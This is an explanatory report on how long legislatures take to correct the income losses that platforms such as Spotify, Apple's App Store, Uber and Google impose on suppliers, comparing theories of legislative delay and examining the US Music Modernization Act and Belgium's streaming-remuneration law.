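# How long legislatures take to correct the distributional harms of new digital intermediaries

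## What is being measured: new intermediaries, the people they underpay, and the law's response

A digital intermediary is a company whose software connects those who supply something with those who buy or use it, and which sets or influences the terms between them. Spotify connects musicians with listeners, Apple's App Store software developers with iPhone owners, Uber drivers with passengers, and Google news publishers with readers. Each company's revenue model also determines what its suppliers receive. The company may take a commission on every sale, or put subscription revenue into a pool that suppliers share. It writes this model into its terms of business, which suppliers must accept to reach its customers.

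Sometimes the rule leaves one group with less income or bargaining power while others gain. That loss is a distributional harm, and the people who complain of low pay and ask for a law are the claimants. Here they are songwriters, app developers, drivers and news publishers. A correction is a statute that aims to raise the claimants' income or bargaining power. Court rulings and private deals sometimes have the same result, but they do not count as corrections because the question is how long legislatures take. These cases are also obvious candidates for anyone who needs past examples to forecast laws on how to share the gains from artificial intelligence.

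A platform can change its workers' income substantially without any change in the law. Uber at first kept 20 per cent of each British fare and later 25 per cent, so the driver's share of a £20 fare fell from £16 to £15. In early 2023 Uber chose to introduce "dynamic pricing", under which software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers who had used data-protection law to get their records from Uber. After the change, Uber's median cut rose to 29 per cent (£5.80 of a £20 fare), although its mean cut stayed at 25 per cent. Of 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The drivers were volunteers, and the study could not separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes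 in those months, such as the number of drivers on the road, which may also have contributed to the fall in hourly pay.

### How each model divides the money

Suppose a streaming service has two subscribers who each pay $9 a month. Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue in royalties, about four-fifths of that for recordings and one-fifth for the underlying songs. At those rates, the service keeps $6 of the $18, the owners of the recordings get $9.60, and songwriters and their publishers get $2.40. Spotify pays by share of total plays, so if one subscriber plays a pop song 90 times in the month and the other plays a jazz tune 10 times, the jazz tune earns a tenth of the songwriting money, or 24 cents. A songwriter new to the business typically splits that about evenly with a publisher, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Money for Something* (2018), a briefing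 for the US Congress, and so would get about 12 cents.

Economists call this the pro-rata rule. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) contrasts it with a user-centric rule, under which each subscriber's payment goes only to the music that subscriber played. The jazz tune would then earn half of the $2.40, or $1.20, five times as much as under pro-rata. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) shows more generally that pro-rata favours artists whose listeners stream a lot. Album sales did not raise this question because a percentage of the price went directly to the album's artist, as ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* explains.

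Spotify can also change which tracks are paid from the recording pool. Since April 2024, a track has needed 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months to earn anything from it. By Spotify's figures, tracks below that threshold had earned a total of $40 million a year, and that money now goes to the tracks above it. Spotify's own share did not change, and the rule does not apply to songwriting royalties.

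An app store's split is easier to follow. Apple (2020) set its standard commission at 30 per cent and offered 15 per cent to developers earning up to $1 million a year. On a $10 sale of some digital item, a large developer kept $7 and a small one $8.50. In the European Union the standard rate was still 30 per cent in August 2026, when, as The Irish Times' *Apple introduces App Store changes* (2026) reported, the company announced a cut to 26. Under the terms that Apple (2026) brought in from 1 October, the split also depends on where the customer pays:

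| Where the EU customer buys | Apple's part of $10, standard rate | Apple's part of $10, reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| App Store app, Apple's payment system | $2.60 | $1.50 |
| App Store app, another payment system | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| App Store app, link out to a website | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| App from outside the App Store | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The reduced rates apply to most developers, including those in Apple's small-business programme. A developer who avoids Apple's payment system still has to pay someone else to process card payments, so the saving is smaller than it appears in the table.

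*FairFare* (2025), a study conducted with a drivers' union, collected records of 76,625 Uber rides by 45 drivers in the United States. The average passenger paid $24.71, of which $7.44 was Uber's fee, $13.60 the driver's base pay and $2.82 the tip. The remaining 85 cents falls outside those categories. The study put Uber's average cut at 30 per cent of the fare, excluding tips. Applying the same formula to the averages above gives 34 per cent, because an average of many percentages need not equal a percentage calculated from averages. Disputes about how much an intermediary takes often depend on details of this kind.

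News links are unusual because Google and the publisher do not divide a single payment. An advertiser pays Google when a searcher clicks on an advertisement. If the searcher clicks on the headline instead, the publisher gets a visit and has to earn money from it through its own advertising or subscriptions. Silva (2020), who ran Google's business in Australia, estimated what each side gained there in *A fact-based discussion about news online*. Google earned about A$10 million a year from advertisements on possible news queries. Publishers received 3.44 billion visits from Google in 2018, which she valued at about A$218 million, using a figure of 6.3 cents per visit from a European study by the consultancy Deloitte. On these numbers, publishers already gained far more from the exchange than Google did.

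Publishers' advocates count far more searches as news. Holder, Mateen and colleagues (2023), in *Paying for News*, proposed that Google and US publishers divide news-related revenue equally, and put the publishers' half at 17.5 per cent of all Google's search advertising. Semafor's *Publishers should seek billions from Google, study argues* supplies the step in between. About half of searches look for information, 70 per cent of people in a Swiss study preferred results that included journalism, and the product of the two is 35 per cent. So out of $100 of search advertising, $35 counts as news revenue and publishers should get $17.50. (The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder, paid for part of the work.)

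The equal split is open to argument. A rival estimate, the Fehr study, gave publishers 40 per cent, as the Columbia Journalism Review reported, which would give them $14 instead of $17.50. But the definition of a news search matters much more. Silva put news at just over 1 per cent of Australian queries. If advertising money were spread evenly over queries, an equal split on her definition would give publishers about 50 cents of the $100. In Poynter (2024), two of the *Paying for News* researchers said their different definition was one reason their number was so large.

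### Who loses, and compared with what

Whether these effects count as harm is disputed, because every one of these models also leaves people better off. Australia's competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), described both harms and benefits in 2019. Its *Holistic, dynamic reforms needed to address dominance of digital platforms* announced an inquiry report that found news producers reliant on the platforms and struggling to earn from their content there. In a speech, *The Digital Platforms Inquiry* (2019), the regulator also credited Google and Facebook with "enormous social and economic benefits to consumers and businesses alike". Pash (2019), in *Here's who gets the biggest share of each $100 spent*, reported the ACCC's estimate that, of every $100 spent on online advertising excluding classifieds, $47 went to Google, $24 to Facebook and $29 to everyone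 else. The estimate does not show how much of the two companies' $71 publishers would have earned if neither company existed.

Some suppliers gain as well. The pop songwriter in the streaming example does better under pro-rata, and 21 of the 114 British Uber drivers earned more per hour after the change. Spotify points out that the artist ranked 10,000th on its service in 2017 received $34,000 in royalties that year, while the artist at that rank in 2024 received $131,000. Apple defends its commission as payment for the value it creates for developers.

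The size of the apparent harm depends heavily on the baseline year. According to the Congressional Research Service, streaming and similar services grew from about 9 per cent of US spending on recorded music in 2011 to about 67 per cent in 2017, while total spending rose from $7.6 billion to $8.5 billion. Songwriters complained throughout this period. Yet after inflation, spending in 2017 was still nearly two-thirds below its peak in 1999, the year the file-sharing service Napster opened. Songwriters can therefore accurately point to a collapse since 1999, and streaming companies to a recovery since 2011. Much of the collapse came before Spotify reached the United States in 2011.

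A correction therefore moves income from some people to others rather than simply repairing damage. When the commission on a $10 sale falls from 30 per cent to 26, the developer gains the 40 cents that Apple loses, at least until one of them changes a price. If a legislature imposed the user-centric rule on streaming, the jazz songwriter's extra 96 cents would come from the pop songwriter, and the service would still keep its $6. "Harm" here means that one group lost income or bargaining power under a revenue model, whether or not the loss was unjust.

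### Four dates and three lags

Every case has four dates. The first is the launch, when the revenue model arrives in the jurisdiction, meaning the country or state whose legislature could act. For Spotify in the United States, that is 2011. The second is the first official inquiry into the harm or the first bill about it, whichever is earlier. The third is enactment, when the statute passes; a few days between the last vote and a signature make no difference on this scale. The fourth is the first effect, when the law first brings about a payment or someone can first enforce a duty under it, whichever is earlier.

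Either kind of effect can occur without the other. Japan's law on smartphone software took effect on 18 December 2025, according to CSIS's *Starting Up the Competition*, and obliged Apple and Google to open up app distribution and payment. That counts as an effect even if no developer had yet saved any money. In Australia, platforms agreed to pay news businesses before the law bound any platform. The ACCC's *News media bargaining code* explains that the code binds only platforms that the Treasurer, the finance minister, "designates". The Treasurer had designated none when the Treasury reviewed the code in December 2022, but by then Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed over 30 deals with news businesses. The review judged these highly unlikely to have happened without the code. Payments under private deals like these count as an effect of the statute where there is similar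 evidence.

Three lags follow from the dates:

- launch-to-law lag = enactment minus launch
- inquiry-to-law lag = enactment minus first inquiry or bill
- law-to-effect lag = first effect minus enactment

The launch-to-law lag normally includes the inquiry-to-law lag, and the difference between them is the time before any official body took up the complaint. If a business model launches in 2010, an inquiry opens in 2016, a law passes in 2019 and money arrives in 2021, the launch-to-law lag is nine years, six of them before the inquiry opened. The inquiry-to-law lag is three years, and the law-to-money lag is two.

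The choice of start date can change the answer by a factor of four or more, as Australia's news code shows. Parliament passed the code on 25 February 2021, a little over three years after 4 December 2017, when the Treasurer ordered the ACCC's inquiry into digital platforms. The launch of the model is much harder to date, because advertising beside search results and social media posts grew gradually. The ACCC's preliminary report of December 2018 described ten years of substantial growth in the use of Google and Facebook (quoted in Digital Regulation Platform, *Australia’s Digital Platforms Inquiry*). It also recorded a decade of falling print advertising, and a drop in newspapers' classified advertising from A$2 billion in 2001 to A$200 million in 2016 (extracts in a law blog, *ACCC Digital Platforms Inquiry*, 2018).

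| Start date | Time to enactment |
|---|---|
| 2001, before the fall in classified advertising | about 20 years |
| About 2008, start of the decade the ACCC described | about 12 years |
| 4 December 2017, Treasurer orders the inquiry | 3.2 years |
| 26 July 2019, ACCC publishes its final report | 1.6 years |
| 20 April 2020, government asks the ACCC for a code | 10 months |

Two of these dates are poor starting points. Classified advertising went largely to specialist websites for jobs, cars and houses, so counting from 2001 includes the effects of other intermediaries. The request of April 2020 came more than two years after officials had begun studying the problem. The other two dates are both defensible. Counting from 2008 measures how long publishers lived with the model before they got a law, while counting from 2017 measures how long the state took once it had begun studying the problem.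 Australia can therefore be said to have taken either three years or twelve, but comparisons with other countries are valid only if they use the same kind of starting date. When a launch cannot be dated to within a year or two, the delay should be given as a range.

### Base rates, reference classes and open cases

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in similar past cases. For example, if 4 of 10 countries had passed a law on app-store commissions within ten years of the store's launch, the base rate would be 40 per cent. These numbers are invented. A forecaster considering an eleventh country would start from that figure and adjust it for that country's circumstances.

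The reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. Choosing it takes judgement, and sensible people can choose differently. "Laws that make search engines pay for news" is a narrow class with few members, so one unusual country can swing the result. "Laws that limit what a digital intermediary may take" has more members, but a taxi driver and a newspaper owner have rather little in common. If the class contains only places that passed a law, the base rate for passing one is 100 per cent by construction, and this error can go unnoticed.

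The places left out of such a class are mostly open cases, jurisdictions with the harm but no correction yet. We know only that an open case's lag exceeds the time elapsed so far, and statisticians call such an observation censored. In another invented example, the same revenue model arrived in five countries in the same year. Three passed laws after four, six and eight years, and the other two still have none after twelve. The three completed lags average six years. Including the open cases at twelve years each, the least they can be, raises the average to 8.4 years, and it will rise with every year that the two legislatures wait. The median is eight years regardless of when, or whether, those two pass laws.

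## Four views of why correction is slow or fast

A base rate gives the usual length of a delay but not its cause. Forecasters need both, because a delay caused by slow parliaments would probably recur with AI, while one caused by a particular company's lobbying might not. Some scholars say that technology moves faster than law, and others that legislatures act early and copy one another. Others explain the pace by the relative strength of claimants and companies, and a few argue that legislatures are usually right to wait.

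### Technology outruns the law

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. If a parliament had capped an app store's commission in its first year, the cap would have disrupted few plans, but nobody could have shown which developers would be underpaid without it, or by how much. Ten years later, developers could show this from their accounts, but the store's owner could argue that a cap would disrupt an industry built on the existing terms.

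Collingridge's dilemma is about what governments know and when. Lawyers have added the pacing problem, the complaint that technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules for it, so the gap keeps growing. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University who did much to establish the idea, warned that rules for such technologies "are likely to be outdated before the ink dries".

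Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, listed three reasons law lags behind technology in an article for the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018). New technologies build on one another as their components get cheaper. For example, the price of moving data over the internet fell from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to two cents in 2017. The public gets used to new services and resists losing them. American government has patched its old rules with temporary fixes for so long that it has trouble changing any of them. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), he added that technology bills rank low among Congress's priorities, and that a new problem tends to crowd out the last one just as legislators begin to understand it.

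Of these causes, the public's attachment to new services is most directly related to distributional harm. A listener who pays $9 a month for access to almost any song benefits from the same revenue model that pays the jazz songwriter 12 cents, so legislators who want to help the songwriter have to consider the listener too.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay in governing robots and other machines that act in the physical world into parts. Observational lag is the time before officials can reliably see where companies use the machines and with what effect. Institutional lag runs from a verified warning sign to a substantive response. Distributive lag runs from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support. Liu counts a response as substantive only if a government changes an enforceable duty, opens a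 formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded scheme or delivers material help. Speeches and preliminary consultations do not count.

These measures differ from the three lags defined earlier. The inquiry that Australia's Treasurer ordered in December 2017 would probably count as a substantive response, so Liu's institutional lag would end on the day the inquiry-to-law lag begins. A country can therefore respond promptly by Liu's measure and still take years to pass a law.

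Liu expects AI to lengthen the delay. In a warehouse, for example, robots may take over the carrying while people keep picking and packing. Because everyone still has a job, employment figures do not change, although hours and pay may already be falling. The owners of the models and machines gain early, while support for workers usually starts only after someone has formally lost a job. Liu therefore proposes, among other remedies, adjustment measures that start when a set trigger is reached. This is a prediction, since Liu does not measure the lag in any industry and accepts that general-purpose robots are still mostly in research, pilot projects or early commercial use.

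The pacing problem explains some delays better than others. It fits cases where the revenue model keeps changing. A law written around Uber's fixed commission in Britain, for example, would have been out of date once the company brought in dynamic pricing. But Apple kept its standard commission in the European Union at 30 per cent until 2026. Legislators who wanted to change that rate had years to act while it stayed the same, so something other than the speed of technology must explain why they took so long.

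### Legislatures act early and copy one another

Some people expect legislatures to act quickly once somebody has named a harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by the American legal scholar Dickinson, supports this view by describing a recurring cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate, a habit he regrets. By one count he cites, American legislators introduced about 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025. Most bills fail, but the threat of a ballot initiative can make one succeed, as it did with California's privacy law of 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for an initiative on privacy, and state legislators hurried through their own version to head it off because they cannot amend a law that voters pass in that way.

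Once one legislature has acted, others may follow. Political scientists call this diffusion, and they usually describe four ways in which it happens:

- coercion, as when a trading partner makes a law the condition of a trade agreement
- competition between countries, for investment for example
- learning from another country's results
- emulation of a country that others respect

In the traditional account, policies spread mainly through learning. A few countries try a policy, others see that it works, and after a tipping point adoption speeds up. Ordinary competition law spread in roughly this pattern, slowly at first and then rapidly from the 1990s.

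Jiravuttipong (2026), in *The Global Race to Rein in Big Tech*, argues that digital competition rules broke the pattern. These rules set out in advance what the largest platforms must and must not do, so regulators need not prove a separate case each time. The main model is the European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022. Other countries began work on similar rules while the EU was still drafting its own, so they could not have been learning from its results. Jiravuttipong attributes this to the EU having set the agenda and the lack of a rival model. The EU's text was also detailed but easy to adapt, it promised a lighter regulatory burden, and its emphasis on fairness and protecting small firms appealed to politicians elsewhere.

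Elections may help too. Jiravuttipong cites the legal scholar Katerina Linos, who found that voters rarely know the details of a reform and are more willing to trust one that a prominent country has adopted. A politician can therefore point to a foreign law as a sign of competence before anyone knows whether the law works. This pattern may hold well beyond Europe, since HKU Law (2025), a University of Hong Kong blog, describes the EU act as a blueprint for countries in South-East Asia.

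Companies can also spread a law to other countries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. A global company complies with the strictest regime it faces and then lobbies other countries to adopt the same rules, since it has already paid to comply and its smaller competitors have not. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) give the American example of California's flammability rule for furniture, which became the national standard in practice and spread the use of flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic.

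This mechanism is probably weaker for distributional harm. A furniture maker saves money by making one kind of sofa for the whole country, but software can apply a different commission in every country at almost no cost. Apple's new terms of October 2026 cover sales to customers in the European Union, so they don't help a developer selling to customers in Brazil. So if laws on commissions spread, it will mostly be because one parliament copies another.

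For AI, this view suggests a rush of bills soon after the first visible losses, many of them modelled on whichever law came first. The time from inquiry to law should be short wherever a template exists. One weakness of this view is that Jiravuttipong's evidence is mainly about how early countries began, and some later withdrew their drafts. *The Brussels Effect Goes Global*, a map by the think tank CEPA, likewise includes countries that are only discussing a law, which does not yet compensate anyone. Another is that since 2025 the US government has threatened tariffs against countries whose rules it considers unfair to its technology companies, which would make copying an AI law more costly too.

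### Claimants and companies set the pace

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why parliaments hear some groups and not others with an equally good case. A law that raises every songwriter's income also benefits those who did nothing to win it. Each songwriter is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others, and the campaign may never start.

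Let G be what the whole group would gain from a law, s one member's share of that gain, and C the cost of the campaign. A member will pay for the campaign alone only if s × G is greater than C. Suppose a law would move $50 million a year from a streaming company to 50,000 songwriters, and the campaign costs $1 million. The average songwriter would gain $1,000 a year, too little to justify paying for the campaign alone. If five music publishers shared the same $50 million equally, each would gain $10 million a year, and any one of them could profitably pay for the whole campaign. The streaming company would lose the full $50 million a year, so it needs no partners to oppose the law.

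Olson argued that large groups can still organise if they can compel people to contribute or offer something that only members receive. A trade union may do both, by collecting compulsory dues in some workplaces and offering members legal help or insurance. Without these, a large group may stay silent for years. The theory implies that a few big claimants, such as newspaper owners, should get a law sooner than thousands of drivers or songwriters who have lost as much in total.

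Organised companies may also influence what a law contains. Dickinson builds on Olson and on the economist George Stigler, who wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Officials who write rules for AI often lack staff who understand it, so they ask the companies, which recommend rules that match what they already do. Dickinson's example is again the California privacy law, which the industry lobbied to soften rather than block. The industry obtained vague definitions and favourable exceptions, though the law did expand users' rights.

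Mazur and Serafin (2022), in *Stalling the State*, argue that platforms deliberately slow correction. They distinguish five "stalling strategies", based on a study of Uber in Poland and shorter comparisons elsewhere. A company can claim that its business falls outside existing legal categories, drag out court cases, use up local officials' time, hold up new rules, and comply slowly with those that pass.

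Mazur and Serafin argue that stalling gives companies time to build what the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen call platform power. Large companies used to influence governments by threatening to close a factory. A platform has influence because voters use its service every day and will be angry if they lose it. More than 600,000 Londoners, for example, signed a petition to save Uber in the city. Building that kind of following takes years and a great deal of money. The longer a bill is delayed, the more users the company has, so politicians have more to fear from passing it and further delay becomes easier to get. Some politicians also welcome the delay because they can offer constituents cheap rides and new jobs without voting to deregulate taxis.

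Platform power is hard to reconcile with Olson's theory, which implies that passengers should hardly ever organise, because they are even more scattered than drivers and each has little at stake in any one law. But the company can reach them all through its app and pay for the campaign itself, so a scattered group can evidently act quickly if someone richer organises it.

Olson's theory and the stalling argument also imply delays at different stages. If claimants are slow to organise, most of the delay should come before the first inquiry or bill. If companies obstruct, most of it should come afterwards, in the inquiry-to-law and law-to-effect lags. But a slow court case is weak evidence of deliberate stalling, because a company that sincerely believes it is in the right will also defend itself at length.

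Applied to AI, these arguments suggest that large copyright owners would get a law well before freelance illustrators or office workers whose tasks shrink a little each year. They also suggest that any law would arrive late and that AI companies would have helped write it.

### The case for waiting

Dickinson thinks that legislatures should usually leave new technology alone. He argues that the law of contract, negligence and fraud is general and applies to a new invention as soon as it appears. He and Kevin Frazier apply this argument to AI. If a chatbot spreads a damaging falsehood about someone, courts can already use defamation law to decide whether the company that published it was at fault. When a self-driving car crashes and nobody can prove why, courts can make the company show that it took care, as they have sometimes done with defective products.

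The argument rests partly on what legislators can know. The economist Friedrich Hayek observed in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. Dickinson adds that much of it does not exist until someone has to choose. He did not know how much fire insurance he wanted, for example, until he had bought a house and had to decide. A parliament that fixed the songwriters' share of streaming revenue would have to guess how many more songs a higher share would bring, and how many listeners would cancel if the subscription price rose to pay for it.

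Once lawmakers write a guess into a statute, it is hard to remove. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 against hackers, mainly those who broke into government systems. A 1996 amendment extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet, and lower courts then disagreed for years about whether an employee who broke an office computer policy had also broken federal law. The Supreme Court settled the question only in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a number-plate database for private reasons. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 per cent had been updated only once.

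AI laws may age faster still. Dickinson and Frazier point to bills in California and New York that applied their strictest rules to developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They expect ordinary models to cross those thresholds soon, if they haven't already. A levy on AI companies based on computing power would have the same weakness. If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier want each law to expire unless renewed, to start only when the regulator can enforce it, and to include a review of whether it worked. Thierer accepts early restrictions where a harm is, for instance, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. A fall in songwriters' income may be probable and easy to see, but few people would call it catastrophic.

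Defenders of waiting also trust bargaining and competition. Apple halved its commission for small developers in 2020 without a statute requiring it. Thierer's 2018 article cites the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft as proof that markets can move faster than officials, because Firefox and Chrome became serious rivals to Microsoft's browser during the case. The dates weaken this example, since Microsoft settled in 2001, before Firefox (2004) and Chrome (2008) appeared. The settlement also restricted what Microsoft could do to competitors while those browsers were emerging, and nobody knows how they would have fared without it.

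The argument has a larger gap where money is concerned. Courts remedy wrongs, and Dickinson himself says that someone who cannot prove a wrong has no claim. A songwriter who receives 12 cents under a valid contract is usually in that position. A judge may decide whether a company broke the contract or competition law, or whether a driver is really an employee, but seldom decides whether a commission is too high. So for most distributional harms, waiting means leaving the split of the money to negotiation between one large company and thousands of suppliers. A defender of restraint can reply that this is right, because every correction takes money from someone who may have done nothing wrong.

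The main objection to waiting is that the intermediary gets stronger. Customers and suppliers find it hard to switch, the service becomes part of daily life, and the company is better able to resist a law when one comes. Mazur and Serafin call this entrenchment, and it is the later half of Collingridge's dilemma. The claimants also lose money while they wait. A driver who is underpaid by £1 a trip, on 2,000 trips a year, loses £10,000 in five years, and a law that changes only future trips does not repay it.

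Dickinson answers that early laws also entrench large companies, because small ones cannot afford to comply. When Mississippi required social media companies to check users' ages, Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state. His objection is strong against laws that apply to everyone, but much weaker against the Digital Markets Act, which by 2024 applied to seven very large companies and put no direct duties on their small competitors.

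### Where the views part

The four views disagree most about whether scattered claimants wait longer. If Olson is right, songwriters and drivers should wait longer than news publishers for a law in the same country. If legislatures are slow because technology changes quickly, the number of claimants should make little difference, since they all depend on the same parliament.

People on several sides agree that laws spread, though Dickinson and Frazier see a risk that one state's mistake will spread to all the others. It is still unclear whether laws that move money spread as readily as laws on product design or privacy. If they do, countries that act later should get from inquiry to law faster than the first country did, and should complete the laws they begin.

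The pacing account and Mazur and Serafin's account differ on whether companies cause the delay. The pacing account implies that a legislature would be slow even if every company cooperated. If Mazur and Serafin are right, the wait should be longer where a company fights, and most of it should come after officials have taken up the complaint.

It is also unclear how often a statute corrects the harm. A law may pass quickly because the companies helped to weaken it, and a law that gives suppliers more bargaining power may still not raise their income. A short time between a service's launch and the law would then look like success unless payments to suppliers were also checked.

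Finally, the views differ on whether AI resembles these cases. Dickinson holds that new technologies mostly raise old problems, and if so, the record of earlier intermediaries should be a fair guide to AI. Liu thinks embodied AI is different, partly because the company that controls a model may be far from the workplace where the losses fall. An Uber driver can compare the fare with the payment, but a warehouse worker whose hours shrink after robots arrive has no similar figure to show a legislator.

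## Streaming royalties: do scattered claimants wait longest?

Music streaming is a good test of Olson's theory because songwriters and performers are both numerous and are paid from the same subscriptions. American songwriters got their law in October 2018, but American performers still have none. Belgian performers got one in 2022, though no one has yet reported a payment under it.

### Two copyrights in one song

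Every recorded song carries two copyrights. One covers the musical work, meaning the notes and lyrics, and belongs to the songwriter or to a music publisher, a company that licenses songs and collects royalties in return for a share. The other covers the sound recording and usually belongs to a record company. The Congressional Research Service points out that after Taylor Swift and her record company withdrew her music from Spotify in 2014, listeners there could still hear Ryan Adams's cover of her album *1989*. Swift could not stop Adams from recording her songs as long as he paid the government's fixed royalty.

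Congress created the compulsory mechanical licence in 1909, when some members feared that the Aeolian Company, a maker of player pianos, was buying exclusive rights to songs to build a monopoly. Once anyone has released a recording of a song, the licence lets others record it if they pay the royalty. Congress set that royalty at two cents and left it there for nearly 70 years.

An on-demand service also needs the licence, because it copies a file to the listener's device, so it owes the songwriter money for the copy as well as the performance. Performances were easy to license, since societies such as ASCAP and BMI sell a single licence for millions of songs. For the copies, the service had to negotiate with each song's owner or send the owner a notice. That was manageable for a record company with a twelve-song album, but a service with 20 million songs needed 20 million notices.

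Many owners were hard to find because the information attached to a track was sometimes incomplete, and a song may have several writers, each with a different publisher. A service that could not find an owner could send its notice to the Copyright Office instead. Songwriters and publishers who later sued said the services had made little effort to look for them. A songwriter could therefore have thousands of plays and receive royalties for the performances but none for the copies.

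Songwriters were harmed both because their share was small (12 cents for the jazz songwriter in the earlier example) and because some of it never arrived. Congress eventually passed a law that dealt mainly with the missing money.

### How American songwriters got a law

The subscription model reached the United States in December 2001, when Rhapsody began selling unlimited listening for a monthly fee and two services owned by the big record companies, MusicNet and Pressplay, opened. Nobody yet knew what a service owed for a streamed copy. The publishers had agreed in October to let the services start and to settle the price later. Settling it took until 2008, and the price was 10.5 per cent of a service's revenue, less what it paid for performances.

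In June 2006 Lamar Smith, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the Section 115 Reform Act, named after the section of copyright law containing the mechanical licence. It would have let a digital service get a blanket licence, one licence covering every song, from an agent acting for the publishers. A House subcommittee approved the bill, but the full committee never voted on it. Consumer and technology groups had objected that it treated the temporary copies a computer makes while playing a song as needing a licence.

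Spotify therefore arrived in 2011 under the old song-by-song rule. In December 2015 David Lowery, leader of the rock band Cracker, brought a class action that accused the company of streaming songs without licences and sought $150 million. American copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each song that a company deliberately infringes, if the owner registered it in time. Individual songwriters therefore had a reason to act that Olson's songwriters lack, because someone with ten registered songs could win up to $1.5 million without 50,000 colleagues joining in. In 2017 Spotify agreed to pay $43.45 million to settle Lowery's case and a similar one. That December Wixen, a publisher that manages songs by Tom Petty and others, sued Spotify for $1.6 billion.

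The House Judiciary Committee had already begun a review of copyright in 2013 and held hearings in Nashville, Silicon Valley and Los Angeles, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Creation of the Music Modernization Act*. In late 2017 Representative Doug Collins introduced a bill for a blanket licence, which publishers, songwriters and the streaming services supported. Congress later combined it with royalties for recordings made before 1972 and a way of paying producers and sound engineers. The House passed the package by 415 votes to none in April 2018, the Senate passed it unanimously in September, and the president signed the Music Modernization Act on 11 October.

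The streaming services had a good reason to support the Act. It barred anyone who had not sued by the end of 2017 from winning large awards for past unlicensed streams, provided that the service paid the royalties it owed. That deadline was in Collins's bill, and Wixen sued a few days before it.

### What the Music Modernization Act changed

Since 1 January 2021 a streaming service in the United States has needed only one mechanical licence for all songs. It sends its royalties and a record of what people played to the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit organisation that works out who owns each song and pays them. The services also pay the collective's running costs, so these do not come out of the royalties. The Act also requires the Copyright Royalty Board, the panel of judges that sets the rates, to look for the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on.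 Previously the judges also had to consider other aims, such as avoiding disruption to the industry.

In February 2021 the services gave the collective $424 million in old royalties that they had not matched to owners. The collective made its first monthly payments in April, two and a half years after the Act.

Congress left the rest of the revenue model unchanged. Songwriters still share their royalties with publishers as their contracts provide, and the services still pay by share of total plays. Broadcast radio stations still pay songwriters but not performers, and the Act gave performers no direct payment from on-demand streaming. Publishers hold ten of the fourteen votes on the collective's board, and songwriters hold the other four. If nobody claims a royalty for several years, the collective may divide it by market share among publishers, who must pass at least half to their own writers.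 A songwriter who never registers may therefore end up subsidising better-organised ones.

It is hard to say how much the Act has added to songwriters' income. The largest rise in the rate came from a board decision in January 2018, before the Act and under the old standard. It raised the songwriters' and publishers' share of every $10 of a service's revenue from $1.05 to $1.51 over five years, though appeals delayed the final figures until 2023. The first rates under the new standard were set by a settlement and rise only from $1.51 to about $1.54 by 2027. The services might have pushed for less without the new standard, but because the parties settled, it is unclear what the judges would have decided.

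The clearest gain therefore concerns the missing money, both the $424 million and the royalties that now reach their owners each month. Even this gain is limited, because a percentage fixed by statute does not protect claimants very well if the company can change the sum to which it applies. In March 2024 Spotify began to treat its main American subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks, which reduces the revenue on which it pays songwriters. The trade magazine Billboard estimated the loss to songwriters and publishers at about $150 million in the first year. The collective sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in January 2025 but later let the collective amend its complaint.

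### A payment that performers cannot sign away

A singer usually transfers the copyright in a recording to a record company in return for an advance and a royalty. The company keeps the royalties until they cover the advance, so an artist with a large debt from the 1980s may earn nothing from streams today. Complete Music Update's *European Copyright Society says performer ER on streams, like introduced in Belgium* (2026) explains that session musicians, who play on a track for a fee, usually earn nothing from streams. For radio play, however, performers in much of Europe have a legal right to "equitable remuneration", which a collecting society pays them directly whatever their contract says.

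In 2019 the European Union told its members to ensure that creators and performers are better paid online. Article 18 of its copyright directive entitles those who license or transfer their rights to "appropriate and proportionate remuneration", but lets each country choose the method. *Author remuneration in the streaming age* (Senftleben and Izyumenko, 2025) reports that worldwide revenue from music streaming grew from $2.6 billion in 2015 to $20.4 billion in 2024, and argues that creators often see little of the growth.

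Belgium's parliament went further than most with its law of 19 June 2022, which gives authors and performers one right to payment from services such as Spotify and Netflix, and another from platforms such as YouTube, where users upload the material. Authors and performers keep these rights even after transferring their copyright, and cannot sell them or give them up in a contract. Only collecting societies can claim the money from the services.

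Of the $18 paid by the two subscribers in the earlier example, $9.60 goes to the owners of the recordings and the service keeps $6. If the new right were worth 5 per cent of the $9.60, an illustrative figure, performers would share 48 cents, including the guitarist whom the record company hired for an afternoon. If the service can deduct this from what it pays the record companies, they receive $9.12. If it cannot, its share falls to $5.52. Until the service and the record companies know which of them will bear the cost, both have a reason to oppose the law.

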